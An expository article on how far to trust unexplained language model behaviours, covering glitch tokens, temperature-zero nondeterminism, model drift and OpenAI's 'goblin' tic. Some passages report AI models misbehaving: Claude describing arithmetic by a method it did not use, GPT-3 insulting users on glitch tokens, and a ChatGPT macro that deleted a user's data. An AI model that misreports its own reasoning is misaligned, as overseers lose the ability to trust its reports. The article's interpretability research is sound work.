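# Trusting reliable but unexplained language model behaviors outside the conditions where they were found

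## What counts as a reliable but unexplained behavior, and what relying on it involves

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers create it through a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the program predicts text well, rather than by writing its rules by hand. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers in almost all cases do not understand the resulting computations. Users and researchers therefore keep finding behaviors that nobody planned, such as a model that cannot repeat one particular word, test scores that change with the punctuation of the question, or a verbal habit that appears only when the model writes as one character. Many of these behaviors recur so reliably that people publish them or build on them before anyone knows why they happen. Whether that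 is reasonable depends on how far the behavior extends beyond the conditions where it was found and how serious a mistake would be.

### Basic terms

Models read and write *tokens*, chunks of text that can be a word, part of a word or a single character. For the Claude models, a token covers about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The *tokenizer* splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Each token in the vocabulary has an *embedding vector*, a list of numbers learned during training that represents the token inside the model.

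To produce text, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and software uses these scores to pick the next token. *Sampling temperature* controls how random the pick is. If token i has score z_i and the temperature is T, the chance of picking it is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j. Lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely to be picked, and at temperature zero the software always picks it.

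A *prompt* is the text given to a language model. A *system prompt* contains the application developer's standing instructions. OpenAI's version is the developer message, which takes priority over what the user types, as OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* explains. *Prompt format* is a prompt's layout (labels, spacing, punctuation, order), as opposed to what it asks. A *persona* is the character a chat model writes as. *Fine-tuning* trains an already trained model further on additional data, and developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant.

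A *quirk* is a behavior that recurs under stated conditions and whose cause was unknown when someone found it. A single odd answer is not a quirk, and neither is a refusal that the developer trained on purpose. A behavior remains a quirk even if someone later works out its cause. The *scope* of a claim about a quirk is the set of prompts, tasks, models, settings and dates over which the claim is meant to hold.

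### Four things that people call an explanation

Ask why a quirk happens and you may get any of four answers, which support quite different predictions.

The *trigger* is the feature of the input or setting that makes the quirk appear or become more frequent. Researchers can find one just by comparing prompts carefully. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, describes an experiment in which relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that GPT models had seemed to show. The label is the trigger in that experiment, but why it matters is still unknown.

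The *training cause* is the data, reward or tokenizer choice that produced the behavior. For example, some models agree with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". Lin classes this among the artifacts of training, which include a bias toward agreement that can arise when developers reward the responses human raters prefer. If such rewards caused the behavior, other models trained with similar rewards are the obvious place to look for it. Knowing the training cause still doesn't explain what happens inside the model between question and answer.

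That internal computation is the *mechanism*, and researchers can test a proposed mechanism by intervening on it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes one such test. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude answers Austin, and the researchers found an intermediate step that represents Texas. When they replaced it with the representation of California, the output changed to Sacramento. This is better evidence than a correlation because changing the step changed the answer. The researchers concede that their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

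The last is the *model's own account*, the text it produces when asked why it did something. The same Anthropic work shows that this account can be very different from the actual mechanism. Claude adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one of which estimates the sum while another determines the last digit. When the researchers asked how it got 95, its output described the standard method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but learned to do arithmetic separately. Such an account may be a useful hypothesis, but it needs the same testing as any other.

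Sharkey and colleagues hold that someone understands a network's decision-making if knowledge of its mechanisms lets them predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach some other practical goal. This is a demanding standard, and a plausible explanation alone does not meet it. A well-tested trigger may predict a quirk well on prompts that resemble those already tried, but it may fail on prompts that differ from them.

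### Six directions in which a finding can be extended

Suppose a tester reports that model M failed to repeat string S in 19 of 20 tries, all using one wording, in one chat application, on one afternoon. The report supports an *existence claim*, which says that at least one system behaved in a certain way at least once under stated conditions. Readers will usually infer a broader claim from it.

| Direction | What a reader may conclude | How the conclusion could fail |
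|---|---|---|
| Rewordings | M fails on S however the request reads | M copies S correctly when it stands in quotation marks |
| Tasks | M also cannot spell, define or translate S | Only copying fails |
| Settings and interface | M fails at any temperature, under any system prompt, in any application | The chat application altered S before M received it |
| Versions of one model | The next release of M fails too | The new release has a different tokenizer |
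| Other model families | Language models in general fail on S | S is a single token only in M's vocabulary |
| Later dates | M will still fail next month | The provider changes the model or the software around it |

Each of these extensions can hold or fail separately from the others, so the one sentence about 19 tries out of 20 is compatible with 64 different claims, from the bare finding to the finding extended in all six directions. The conclusions that reach past the tested systems and conditions are *general claims*. Another twenty tries with the same prompt would pin down the failure rate for that prompt and leave every row of the table where it was. There is also the slide from S to "strings like S". That one is harder to test, because someone first has to say what makes a string similar in the relevant way, and it is difficult to do so without some idea of the cause. (Glitch tokens,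 vocabulary entries that a model fails to repeat, spell or interpret correctly, are the real counterpart of S.)

Switching model versions often changes the settings as well as the model. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists differences from Claude Opus 5 that appear even if customers don't change their code. The effort level sets how much the model reasons before it answers. Requests that don't specify it ran at high effort on Opus 5 but run at medium on Opus 5.5. Users also can't turn reasoning off on Opus 5.5, so a quirk found on Opus 5 with reasoning off can't be tested under the same setting on the newer model.

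A model's behavior may change over time even when its name stays the same. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) from 10 providers. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x", requested a single token, and recorded the probabilities of the most likely tokens. They flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 involved models with public weights, where users might expect more stability. No provider confirmed a particular change, though Nebius AI replied that it makes changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish a modified model from new hardware or software, and a shift in the probabilities after "x" may not affect the behavior a given user cares about. Still, anyone who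 relies on a behavior a month after finding it is assuming that the model is the same, and users can rarely check this.

### Repeatability, and why temperature zero does not guarantee it

Repeating a test guards only against random error, even if a quirk appears in 20 tries out of 20. If something in the setup pushes every result the same way, the results will agree with one another and all be misleading. Lin describes such scores as "reproducible yet invalid". For example, a clinical thermometer in boiling water gives the same maximum reading each time. Lin also recounts a study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on a personality questionnaire stayed stable for about four months and across two versions of the model, but its personality profile shifted when prompts assigned it a character.

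Testers often set the temperature to zero to remove chance. Lin correctly writes that the model then picks the most probable token deterministically, but is too optimistic in expecting near-perfect consistency between tests on hosted services. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) explains why.

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Horace He argues that this order varies in language models because servers process requests from many users in batches. The size of a batch affects the order of the additions and depends on how busy the server is, so one user's output depends on other users' traffic. He rejects the common theory that graphics processors add numbers in whatever order their parallel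 cores happen to finish, because the routines that run a language model give identical results every time they process an identical batch.

He ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on a large Qwen model and got 80 different completions. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they diverged: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With replacement routines that keep the order of addition fixed whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. These routines are slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, the same workload took 42 seconds instead of 26.

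How much this variation between runs matters depends on the quirk. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation in individual token probabilities and found it negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A model that almost always garbles S will keep doing so, but a preference near an even split may flip with server load. The amount of variation also depends on the model. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats at temperature zero gave different outputs about a quarter of the time for GPT-4o-mini and less than a tenth of the time for Llama 3.1 8B. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that models that write out long reasoning are especially susceptible, since a rounding difference in an early token can change the rest of the chain of thought.

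On many current models the temperature setting does nothing or no longer exists. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) documents that OpenAI's reasoning models return an error when a direct request sets a temperature, and that the same request succeeds through the routing service OpenRouter but the setting has no effect. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the value and ignores it. Anthropic removed the parameter in the October 2026 version of its interface, according to its *Model deprecations*. Testers who report using temperature zero may therefore have requested a setting that the system never applied.

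Even where setting the temperature to zero works, it changes what is being measured. A token with a probability of 0.6 appears in about six tries out of ten at temperature 1 and in practically all of them at temperature zero, so a behavior that appears every time at temperature zero can be a fairly mild tendency in ordinary use. *GYROval* (2026) cites a calculation by Miller in which the same change in temperature moves the expected score on a true/false test from 2/3 to 3/4.

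### Kinds of reliance

Citing a quirk only to show that it existed requires the least evidence. The exact prompt, model version, settings, date and raw outputs are enough, and the claim stays true if the quirk later vanishes. The record has to be good because the test may become impossible to repeat. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, and acknowledges that researchers lose access to models for comparative studies when it retires them.

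Using a quirk as a tool requires more conditions to hold. Suppose someone sends S to an unlabeled chat service to find out whether M is running behind it. M must still fail to copy S under whatever system prompt the service adds, and other models must copy S correctly, or the test will identify the wrong model. The user can reduce the risk of error by combining several such strings and checking the result against other clues.

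A company that builds a product around a quirk needs it to hold over time for the inputs customers send. OpenAI warns that even snapshots (dated versions) within one model family can give different results. It advises developers to pin an application to one snapshot and to build tests that monitor behavior. This is sensible and doesn't require knowing why the quirk exists. But pinning does not protect against the undisclosed changes that Chauvin and colleagues looked for, and a test suite catches only the failures that its prompts trigger.

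Treating a regularity as assurance that a model is safe is the most demanding use. Suppose M refuses a dangerous request in all 500 tests. The assurance must also cover requests nobody has tried, including those an attacker will choose because they differ from the 500. A long run of refusals does not prove that M always refuses, though one documented failure would refute it. Chauvin and colleagues add that regulators tend to assess a system once and then assume that the provider keeps serving the same model. Knowledge of mechanisms might justify more confidence. Sharkey and colleagues present this as a main promise of their field but admit that it has a long way to go.

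We need evidence on two questions. The first is how to bound a quirk, which means stating the prompts, tasks, settings, models and dates over which it holds, and how often it fails there. The second is which uses require someone to know the cause before relying on the quirk, and in which of the four senses.

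## Glitch tokens: a chance discovery followed by scans of whole vocabularies

Glitch tokens are real counterparts of the string S in the example above. Two researchers found them by accident in early 2023 and could only guess at the cause. Others later worked out most of how training caused them and used this to predict failures in models whose internals they could not inspect. Many of those predictions were correct, although the sign that led to the original discovery did not work on later models.

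### The discovery

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, report a chance discovery they made while developing a way to search for prompts that make a language model produce a chosen output. They examined the embedding vectors of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary shared by OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. They grouped the vectors with k-means clustering, which also computes the center, or centroid, of each group. To see what a group had in common, they looked up the token nearest to its center.

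Many of the groups made sense, but the tokens nearest to their centers did not. The same few strings kept appearing, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp" (the space is part of the token), " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Most didn't belong to the group whose center they were nearest to. Rumbelow and Watkins first guessed, wrongly, that these tokens had the shortest vectors. Their second guess, that many of them lay closest to the average of the whole vocabulary, was right for GPT-J, an open model that uses the same tokens.

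Web searches explained little, so they asked ChatGPT about the strings. It repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute". They then wrote twelve versions of a request to repeat a string and sent them to a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The model evaded the request, produced unrelated words, spelled out nonsense letter by letter, or insulted the user, as when it answered "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk." Some replies varied between identical runs at temperature zero, which they attributed to rounding errors.

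Rumbelow and Watkins next tested the entire vocabulary by putting every token into a request to repeat it. Automatic matching ruled out all but a few thousand. They then had ChatGPT copy the remaining tokens in lists of 50, which left 374. They sorted these by hand into about 133 "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused" tokens. The "merely confused" tokens are often pieces of familiar words. For example, ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website".

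The behavior was reliable on any given day but didn't last. ChatGPT at first repeated " Smartstocks" as "Followers" over many tries. A couple of weeks later it wrote "406", and after that it stalled at the opening quotation mark. By February 14, 2023, OpenAI seemed to have patched ChatGPT, while the GPT-3 models in its developer playground still responded abnormally.

The failure also depended on how the string was tokenized. A reader of the follow-up post, Rumbelow and Watkins's *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), noticed that ChatGPT failed on "rawdownload" inside quotation marks but repeated it correctly without them. Inside quotation marks, the word reaches the model as the single token "rawdownload". Without them, a space comes before the word, and the tokenizer splits it into two ordinary tokens, " raw" and "download". A tester who knew only that ChatGPT failed on this word would have wrongly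 expected it to fail without the quotation marks too.

Many of the strings looked like scraps from online shops, game logs and Reddit threads. Rumbelow and Watkins tentatively suggested that this material had been used to build the tokenizer but not to train the models, which would mean the models had hardly ever encountered the resulting tokens. They admitted that they had no good argument for why such tokens should be near the average vector. In a follow-up, they soon reported that this pattern held for GPT-J and the small version of GPT-2, but that in the largest GPT-2 the odd tokens tended to be as far from the average as possible.

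### How a token ends up barely trained

Land and Bartolo (2024) made the explanation much firmer in *Fishing for Magikarp* by examining models whose weights anyone can download. Glitch tokens can arise because developers usually build the tokenizer before they train the model, and often use different text for each.

The usual method for building a vocabulary is byte-pair encoding. The algorithm starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighboring tokens in a sample of text into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. A string that is very frequent in the sample therefore gets its own token even if it is rare elsewhere. The open project StarCoder2 published the text behind its tokenizer, so Land and Bartolo could trace several strange tokens to their origin. One file with solutions to a Swiss German word game had produced tokens such as "Ostschwizertütsch".

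Byte-pair encoding also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. To build " TheNitromeFan", the algorithm first had to create " TheNitrome", and it never removes such intermediate tokens. The two are numbered 42089 and 42090. Whenever the full name appears, the tokenizer uses the longer token. The shorter one is then used only where " TheNitrome" appears without "Fan", which may be almost never.

Developers then train the model on a second body of text. Each token has an input vector, which the model reads, and an output vector, which determines the token's score as a possible next token. Some models use the same vector for both purposes. If h is the model's internal state at some position and e_i is the output vector of token i, the score is z_i = h · e_i. A plain training step changes the output vector by

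−η (p_i − y_i) h,

where η is the step size, p_i is the probability that the model gave to token i, and y_i is 1 if token i was the correct next token and 0 otherwise. For a token that is never correct, y_i is always 0, so every step pushes its vector away from the current h. All such tokens get nearly the same pushes and end up pointing in similar directions.

Apart from weight decay, a separate input vector changes only when its token occurs in the training text. Weight decay, which many developers apply during training, shrinks the model's numbers toward zero. The vector of an absent token therefore fades toward zero, or stays near its random starting value if the developer doesn't apply weight decay. When a user later types the string, the model receives a vector that carries almost no information about it. Land and Bartolo use the term *under-trained tokens* for vocabulary entries so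 rare in the training text that the model barely learned their vectors.

### Finding such tokens from the weights

This account suggests two indicators. For models with separate input vectors, Land and Bartolo used the length (norm) of a token's input vector, ‖e_in,i‖, where a low value is suspicious. For models with shared vectors, they began with a set R of tokens that are almost certainly untrained, such as placeholders that developers reserve and never use. They averaged the output vectors of these tokens,

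u = (1/|R|) Σ_{j∈R} e_j,

and computed every token's cosine distance from that average,

C_i = 1 − (e_i · u) / (‖e_i‖ ‖u‖).

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles, so here too a low value is suspicious.

An indicator only produces candidates, so Land and Bartolo took the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary and tested whether the model could produce each token when the prompt made it very easy. The first prompt showed the token repeatedly as the input and output of a device that copies its input exactly. The second asked an assistant what the token means, and the third repeated the token many times. A token counted as verified only if the model gave it a probability below 1% throughout all three tests. This threshold was deliberately strict, and they acknowledge that some tokens that didn't meet it can still cause errors.

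In most models, Land and Bartolo verified between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary as glitch tokens. In Llama 3 8B, they verified 556 of 128,256 tokens, or about 0.4%. OLMo's training text is public, so they could check their indicators more directly. The indicators correlated with how often each token occurred in training, across ten orders of magnitude. When Land and Bartolo tested all 49,575 of OLMo's testable tokens, they verified 191. Testing only the top 2%, as ranked by the indicators, had verified 175, missing about one in twelve.

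Some developers reuse another model's tokenizer, which makes it possible to test whether under-trained tokens come from a mismatch between the tokenizer's training text and the model's. If so, the same vocabulary should produce more under-trained tokens in a model whose training text differs more from the tokenizer's. Land and Bartolo's counts fit this prediction well.

| Tokenizer | Model | Training text compared with the tokenizer's text | Verified tokens |
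|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | Closer | 49 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | Closer | 67 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | Further removed | 103 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | Further removed | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | Same dataset | 10 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | Same dataset | 14 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | Different dataset | 178 |

The comparison between Pythia and OLMo is more convincing because the two models are about the same size and both have separate input vectors. GPT-2 uses the same vectors for input and output, while GPT-J and Phi-2 do not, so its candidates were chosen with a different indicator from theirs. Nobody assigned tokenizers to models at random, and these models differ in other ways too. Still, the differences are large and in the direction the explanation predicts. The token that gave the phenomenon its name, " SolidGoldMagikarp", also fits the pattern, since it is among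 the verified tokens in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2.

The tokenizer and the training text don't fully determine which tokens are glitch tokens. Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B share a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, but Land and Bartolo verified 3,161 glitch tokens in the smaller model and 800 in the larger one.

### Predictions about models with secret weights

Land and Bartolo also applied what they had learned to commercial models. They couldn't compute indicators for these, so they picked tokens from the published tokenizers that were likely to be under-trained and asked the models to reformat a list of "passwords" containing them without changing any. For Claude 2, they chose long tokens contained in even longer ones, such as "CandidateFaciNum" in "iCandidateFaciNum". Claude 2.1 mishandled some of these. None caused errors in the Claude 3 models, and Anthropic's software indicated that the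 tokenizer had changed. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many of the tokens that were under-trained in open models with the same tokenizer.

These results come from models that are now out of date, but a researcher tested the method again in September 2025. OpenAI had released gpt-oss, a pair of models with public weights that use the same vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens as GPT-4o and GPT-5. This let the researcher look for suspicious vectors in gpt-oss and try the corresponding strings on GPT-5, whose weights are secret. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", for instance, GPT-5 answered with a Malayalam word of roughly similar meaning, apparently "people".

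For a more systematic test, the researcher selected 50 Chinese tokens by their vectors in gpt-oss. Many were advertising phrases from gambling and pornographic websites. The researcher asked five models (GPT-5, its mini and nano versions, and the two gpt-oss models) to translate each token into English and name its language, with four tries per token. The published results cover 49 tokens. GPT-5 got 19 of them wrong on every try and 18 right on every try, with mixed results for the rest. All five models failed every time on 11 tokens. Claude 4, the control, always answered correctly, so the phrases are not difficult in themselves.

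This is a success for causal knowledge. Someone used one model's weights to choose inputs that a different model misread, and the shared tokenizer was the reason to expect this to work. Claude's success rules out difficult phrases as the explanation for the misreadings. But the test had no comparison group of Chinese tokens with ordinary vectors, so we can't tell from it how well the vectors separate bad tokens from good ones.

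Rumbelow and Watkins had found odd tokens near the average vector, and Land and Bartolo had looked for short input vectors. This test instead used the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest vectors in gpt-oss, which lie far from the average. A search based on either earlier method would have put them at the bottom of the list.

It is unclear why these vectors are so long. If the model had never seen these tokens in training, weight decay should have shrunk their vectors. The correct answers suggest that the models had seen at least some of them. Phrases that appear more often on the code-sharing site GitHub also tended to get more correct answers (rank correlation 0.448). Rare exposure may therefore still be the underlying cause, even though it affected these vectors differently. Causal explanations can also hold for some models and not others. The explanation that the model barely learned these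 tokens transferred rather well from GPT-2 to GPT-5, but the claim that their vectors sit near the average had already failed within the GPT-2 family.

New indicators therefore need testing on each model family. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) scores tokens without running the model, by decomposing the matrix of output vectors into its main directions. On gpt-oss-120B, the score picked out a Chinese token that users already knew was a glitch token. This is encouraging, but we can't tell from one known case how many other high-scoring tokens would fail, or how many failing tokens the score would miss.

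### Why the share rose from under 1% to 17%

Anyone can look for glitch tokens by asking a model to repeat each vocabulary entry. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) describes such a search of DeepSeek's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The models mistook " Nameeee" sometimes for an emoji and sometimes for a mathematical expression. The result of a full scan depends heavily on what counts as a failure.

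In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested models on three tasks for every vocabulary entry: repeating the string, spelling it character by character, and counting its characters. A token counted as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three. By this standard, 17.17% of the entries in Llama-3.1-8B and 11.86% in Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model, are glitch tokens. The average over ten models was 14.88%. These rates are much higher than Land and Bartolo's, mostly because the definition is broader.

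| Source | What counts as a failure | Model | Tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumbelow and Watkins | "Truly weird" in the judgment of the two researchers | GPT-3 and ChatGPT | about 133 | 0.3% |
| Rumbelow and Watkins | Still a problem after two rounds of repetition | GPT-3 and ChatGPT | 374 | 0.7% |
| Land and Bartolo | Probability below 1% even when the prompt makes the token very likely | Llama 3 8B | 556 | 0.4% |
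| Tang and colleagues | Inexact repetition | Llama 3.1 8B | 11,733 | 9.1% |
| Tang and colleagues | Inexact repetition or wrong spelling | Llama 3.1 8B | 16,579 | 12.9% |
| Tang and colleagues | Failure on any of the three tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | 22,026 | 17.2% |

The added spelling and counting tasks explain only part of the difference, since they less than double the count. The bigger jump, from 556 to 11,733, is between two tests of repetition. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are different models, but their vocabularies are the same size, and the tests differ enormously in difficulty. Land and Bartolo showed the model the token many times before asking for it, and the token failed only if the model still gave it almost no probability. Tang and colleagues asked once and required an exact match. If a model answers "website" when asked for "bsite", the token fails the second test, but it would pass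 the first if the model picks up the pattern. The exact-match rule may also fail a token just because the model drops the space at its start, which Land and Bartolo saw often. Land and Bartolo tested only 2% of each vocabulary, but the full scan of OLMo suggests that this matters much less.

The broad definition probably also picks up general weakness at spelling and counting. Between 15% and 29% of the glitch tokens in each model failed only the counting task. Tang and colleagues reply that at least 80% of every vocabulary passes this task, so the failures depend largely on the token. That is a fair point, but within each family that shares a vocabulary, models that score higher on general benchmarks have fewer glitch tokens. Glitch tokens make up 12.38% of the vocabulary in Llama-3.1-70B and 17.17% in the 8B version, and 13.75% in Gemma-4-31B and 18.42% in the smaller Gemma-4-E4B. If a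 more capable model can handle the same token, the token's rarity in training can't be the whole reason for the failure.

Both counts can be right, but they suit different purposes. The strict count is better for finding out which strings make a model fail completely. The broad count is more relevant to a company that needs product codes copied exactly, since writing "website" in place of "bsite" would also be an error. Because the counts use different definitions, the difference between them doesn't show that newer models have more glitch tokens.

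### Repairing the input without touching the model

Tang and colleagues counted glitch tokens to repair them, and their repair is also evidence about the cause. The same text can be split into tokens in different ways, as when "rawdownload" could reach ChatGPT as one token or two. Their program, GlitchPatch, checks the tokenizer's output for known glitch tokens and replaces each with shorter tokens that represent the same bytes. This changes how the text is split without changing the text or the model.

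Splitting a string into different tokens should help if the model fails because of one token's vector, but should make little difference if the string is strange or the task is too hard. Across ten models, GlitchPatch repaired an average of 85.10% of the glitch tokens, ranging from 80.50% to 91.04%. This evidence comes from an intervention rather than a correlation, and it supports the view that the token triggers the failure, not the text.

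Two other results suggest that the repair doesn't work mainly by making strings easier to spell or their letters easier to count. Shorter pieces may help with those tasks even when the original token was well trained, in which case the repair would show nothing about training. But among the tokens that failed plain repetition, the average repair rate was still 82.24%. Tang and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted the 32 tokens that follow a glitch token in ordinary passages, a task that involves no spelling or counting. The models' prediction loss fell by 3.8% on average after the repair, so the new pieces were more useful for predicting the text than the glitch token had been.

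Not every split into well-trained pieces repairs a glitch token, contrary to what a simple version of the explanation would predict. Undoing only the last merge that created each glitch token repaired just 38% to 44% of them in three models, partly because some of the resulting pieces were themselves glitch tokens. Splitting them down to characters or bytes repaired at most 54%. To reach 85%, GlitchPatch has to choose a split for each token separately. It lists the ways to build the string from tokens that passed all three tasks, ranks them with a score that is quick to compute, tries up to eight of them, and keeps the best one if it also passes a new set of prompts.

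When eight splits are tried, one could pass by chance, but the final test used different prompts, and on Qwen3.8-27B only about 1.7% of the targets had a stored repair that then failed. With a single candidate per token, the repair rate on that model was already 71.83%. So the search finds splits that work, but nobody has explained why some work and others don't. The under-trained vector explains why the original token fails much better than it explains which replacement will succeed.

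Repairs inside the model also suggest, though less clearly, that the fault enters at the token's vector. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, an earlier method called GlitchEdit, which blends a glitch token's vector with those of normal neighbors, repaired 58.39% of glitch tokens. GlitchProber, which corrects activity in later layers, repaired 24.63%. Its developers had observed that glitch tokens distort attention patterns and the activity of intermediate layers, according to *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025). A repair would be expected to work better at the vector, if the fault enters there, than in later layers. But the two methods differ in many other ways, so the gap may reflect how well each one works rather than where the fault lies.

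The repair also partly carries over to other tasks. Tang and colleagues tested five models on answering questions about named things, copying text exactly and completing code identifiers, all with glitch tokens in the input. GlitchPatch raised the average accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8%. The effect in everyday use is small because glitch tokens are rare. Only 1.9% of the questions in four standard benchmarks contained one.

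Each table of repairs is specific to one tokenizer and one set of weights. Tang and colleagues say that a provider must rebuild the table after any fine-tuning or change of vocabulary, and that rebuilding takes between about 20 minutes and two hours on eight processors. The method also cannot repair the 5% of glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B that have no usable alternative split.

### What the explanation predicts and what it leaves open

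Knowing the cause in training lets testers predict fairly specifically where to find glitch tokens. Likely candidates are long strings from narrow sources, fragments of longer tokens, and entries that were common in the tokenizer's training text but rare in the model's. Models that reuse an existing tokenizer but are trained on different text should have more of them. Two models with the same tokenizer are likely to fail on some of the same strings, and a new tokenizer makes the old list useless. A tester in 2023 who knew only that ChatGPT turned " SolidGoldMagikarp" into "distribute" could not have predicted any of this.

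A model may fail to repeat a glitch token because it barely learned it, but this doesn't predict what the model will write instead, such as an insult for one token and the name of a god for another. Rumbelow and Watkins estimated that about 15% of GPT-3's many thousands of replies to glitch tokens contained " newcom", an ordinary token that GPT-3 could repeat without trouble. GPT-2 and GPT-J didn't do this. Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that " newcom" has a special position among GPT-3's vectors, but they couldn't check because OpenAI had not released the vectors.

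There is a partial mechanism for the failure to repeat. *Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random* starts from the fact that, at temperature zero, the model outputs the token with the highest score h · e_i. Suppose that the vector e_0 lies inside the cloud of the other vectors, so that it is a weighted average of them:

e_0 = a_1 e_1 + … + a_n e_n, where the weights a_i are not negative and add up to 1.

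Then its score is the same weighted average of the other scores:

h · e_0 = a_1 (h · e_1) + … + a_n (h · e_n).

An average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it, so some other token will score at least as high as token 0 whatever the rest of the network computes. The model will therefore practically never write token 0. It would also make sense for training to produce this result, since a model should never write a token that is never correct.

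Checking whether a vector lies inside a cloud with thousands of dimensions was too hard to compute, so the post reports a test with random directions instead. For each of 3 million random values of h, the test recorded which of GPT-J's tokens had the highest score. The 510 tokens that never came first included 85 of the 133 "truly weird" ones. In a control with 50,257 random vectors, every vector came first at least 16 times.

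The overlap is much too large to be chance, but it is imperfect. The argument can't apply to 48 of the weird tokens, which came first at least once. Most of the 510 tokens are not weird, and they include 72 of the first 93 entries in the vocabulary, which are single letters, digits and punctuation marks. GPT-J's real internal states are not random directions, so a token that never comes first in this test may still come first in normal use, as a comma certainly can.

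The mechanism therefore only partly explains why the model fails to repeat these tokens, and it doesn't explain what the model writes instead. How much this matters depends on the use. A company that filters risky strings out of its inputs needs to know which tokens fail, and it can learn most of that from the training cause and a scan of the vocabulary. Someone who wants to recognize a model by its habit of writing "distribute" is relying on the unexplained part, and can only keep testing whether the habit is still there.

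## Reports from deployed chatbots: the goblin habit and a prompt that made Claude write as its user

Researchers can test every entry in a tokenizer's vocabulary because it is a finite list, but there is no such list of the habits a chatbot may pick up. Someone has to notice a habit, usually while using the product, before anyone can investigate how common it is and where it comes from. How much they can learn depends heavily on what they have access to. OpenAI could count words across ChatGPT's traffic and search its own training data when its models began to mention goblins too often. Users who found that Claude Opus 5 sometimes continued their message instead of answering it could only send more messages and compare notes.

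Developers study real use because testers can't think of everything beforehand. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had reasoning models search past ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user's mood got worse, and then judge whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's published rules for its models. Some of the problems would have been hard to find in a laboratory. One user asked for a spreadsheet macro in ambiguous words, and the mistake was discovered only when the macro deleted the user's data. In another conversation, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row with the same offer, which is harmless once but irritating when repeated. But a search that starts from unhappy users will tend to miss habits that users find charming, and users found the goblins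 charming at first.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and "gremlin" by 52%.

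A rise of 175% makes a word 2.75 times as frequent, but the word may still be rare, as it would be if it went from 4 to 11 mentions per million responses. OpenAI didn't find the numbers alarming at the time. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the new model's effect from the effects of anything else that changed in the same weeks, such as the topics users brought up.

With GPT-5.4 the creatures became more common still, and a second analysis compared ChatGPT's personalities. These are personas that users can select, and each one adds its own system prompt. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor who uses humor against pretension. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The remaining 97.5% of responses therefore contained 33.3% of the mentions, and the ratio of mentions per response is

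(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 26.7 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 78.

On average, responses under the Nerdy setting mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. OpenAI reasoned that a fashion picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly, and so identified the Nerdy setting as the trigger. Users chose the personality themselves, and those who chose it may talk more about fantasy games. That could explain part of the difference, but it is hard to believe that it explains a factor of 78. The Nerdy prompt asked for playfulness and didn't mention goblins, so finding the trigger showed OpenAI where to look but didn't explain why the model's playfulness took this form.

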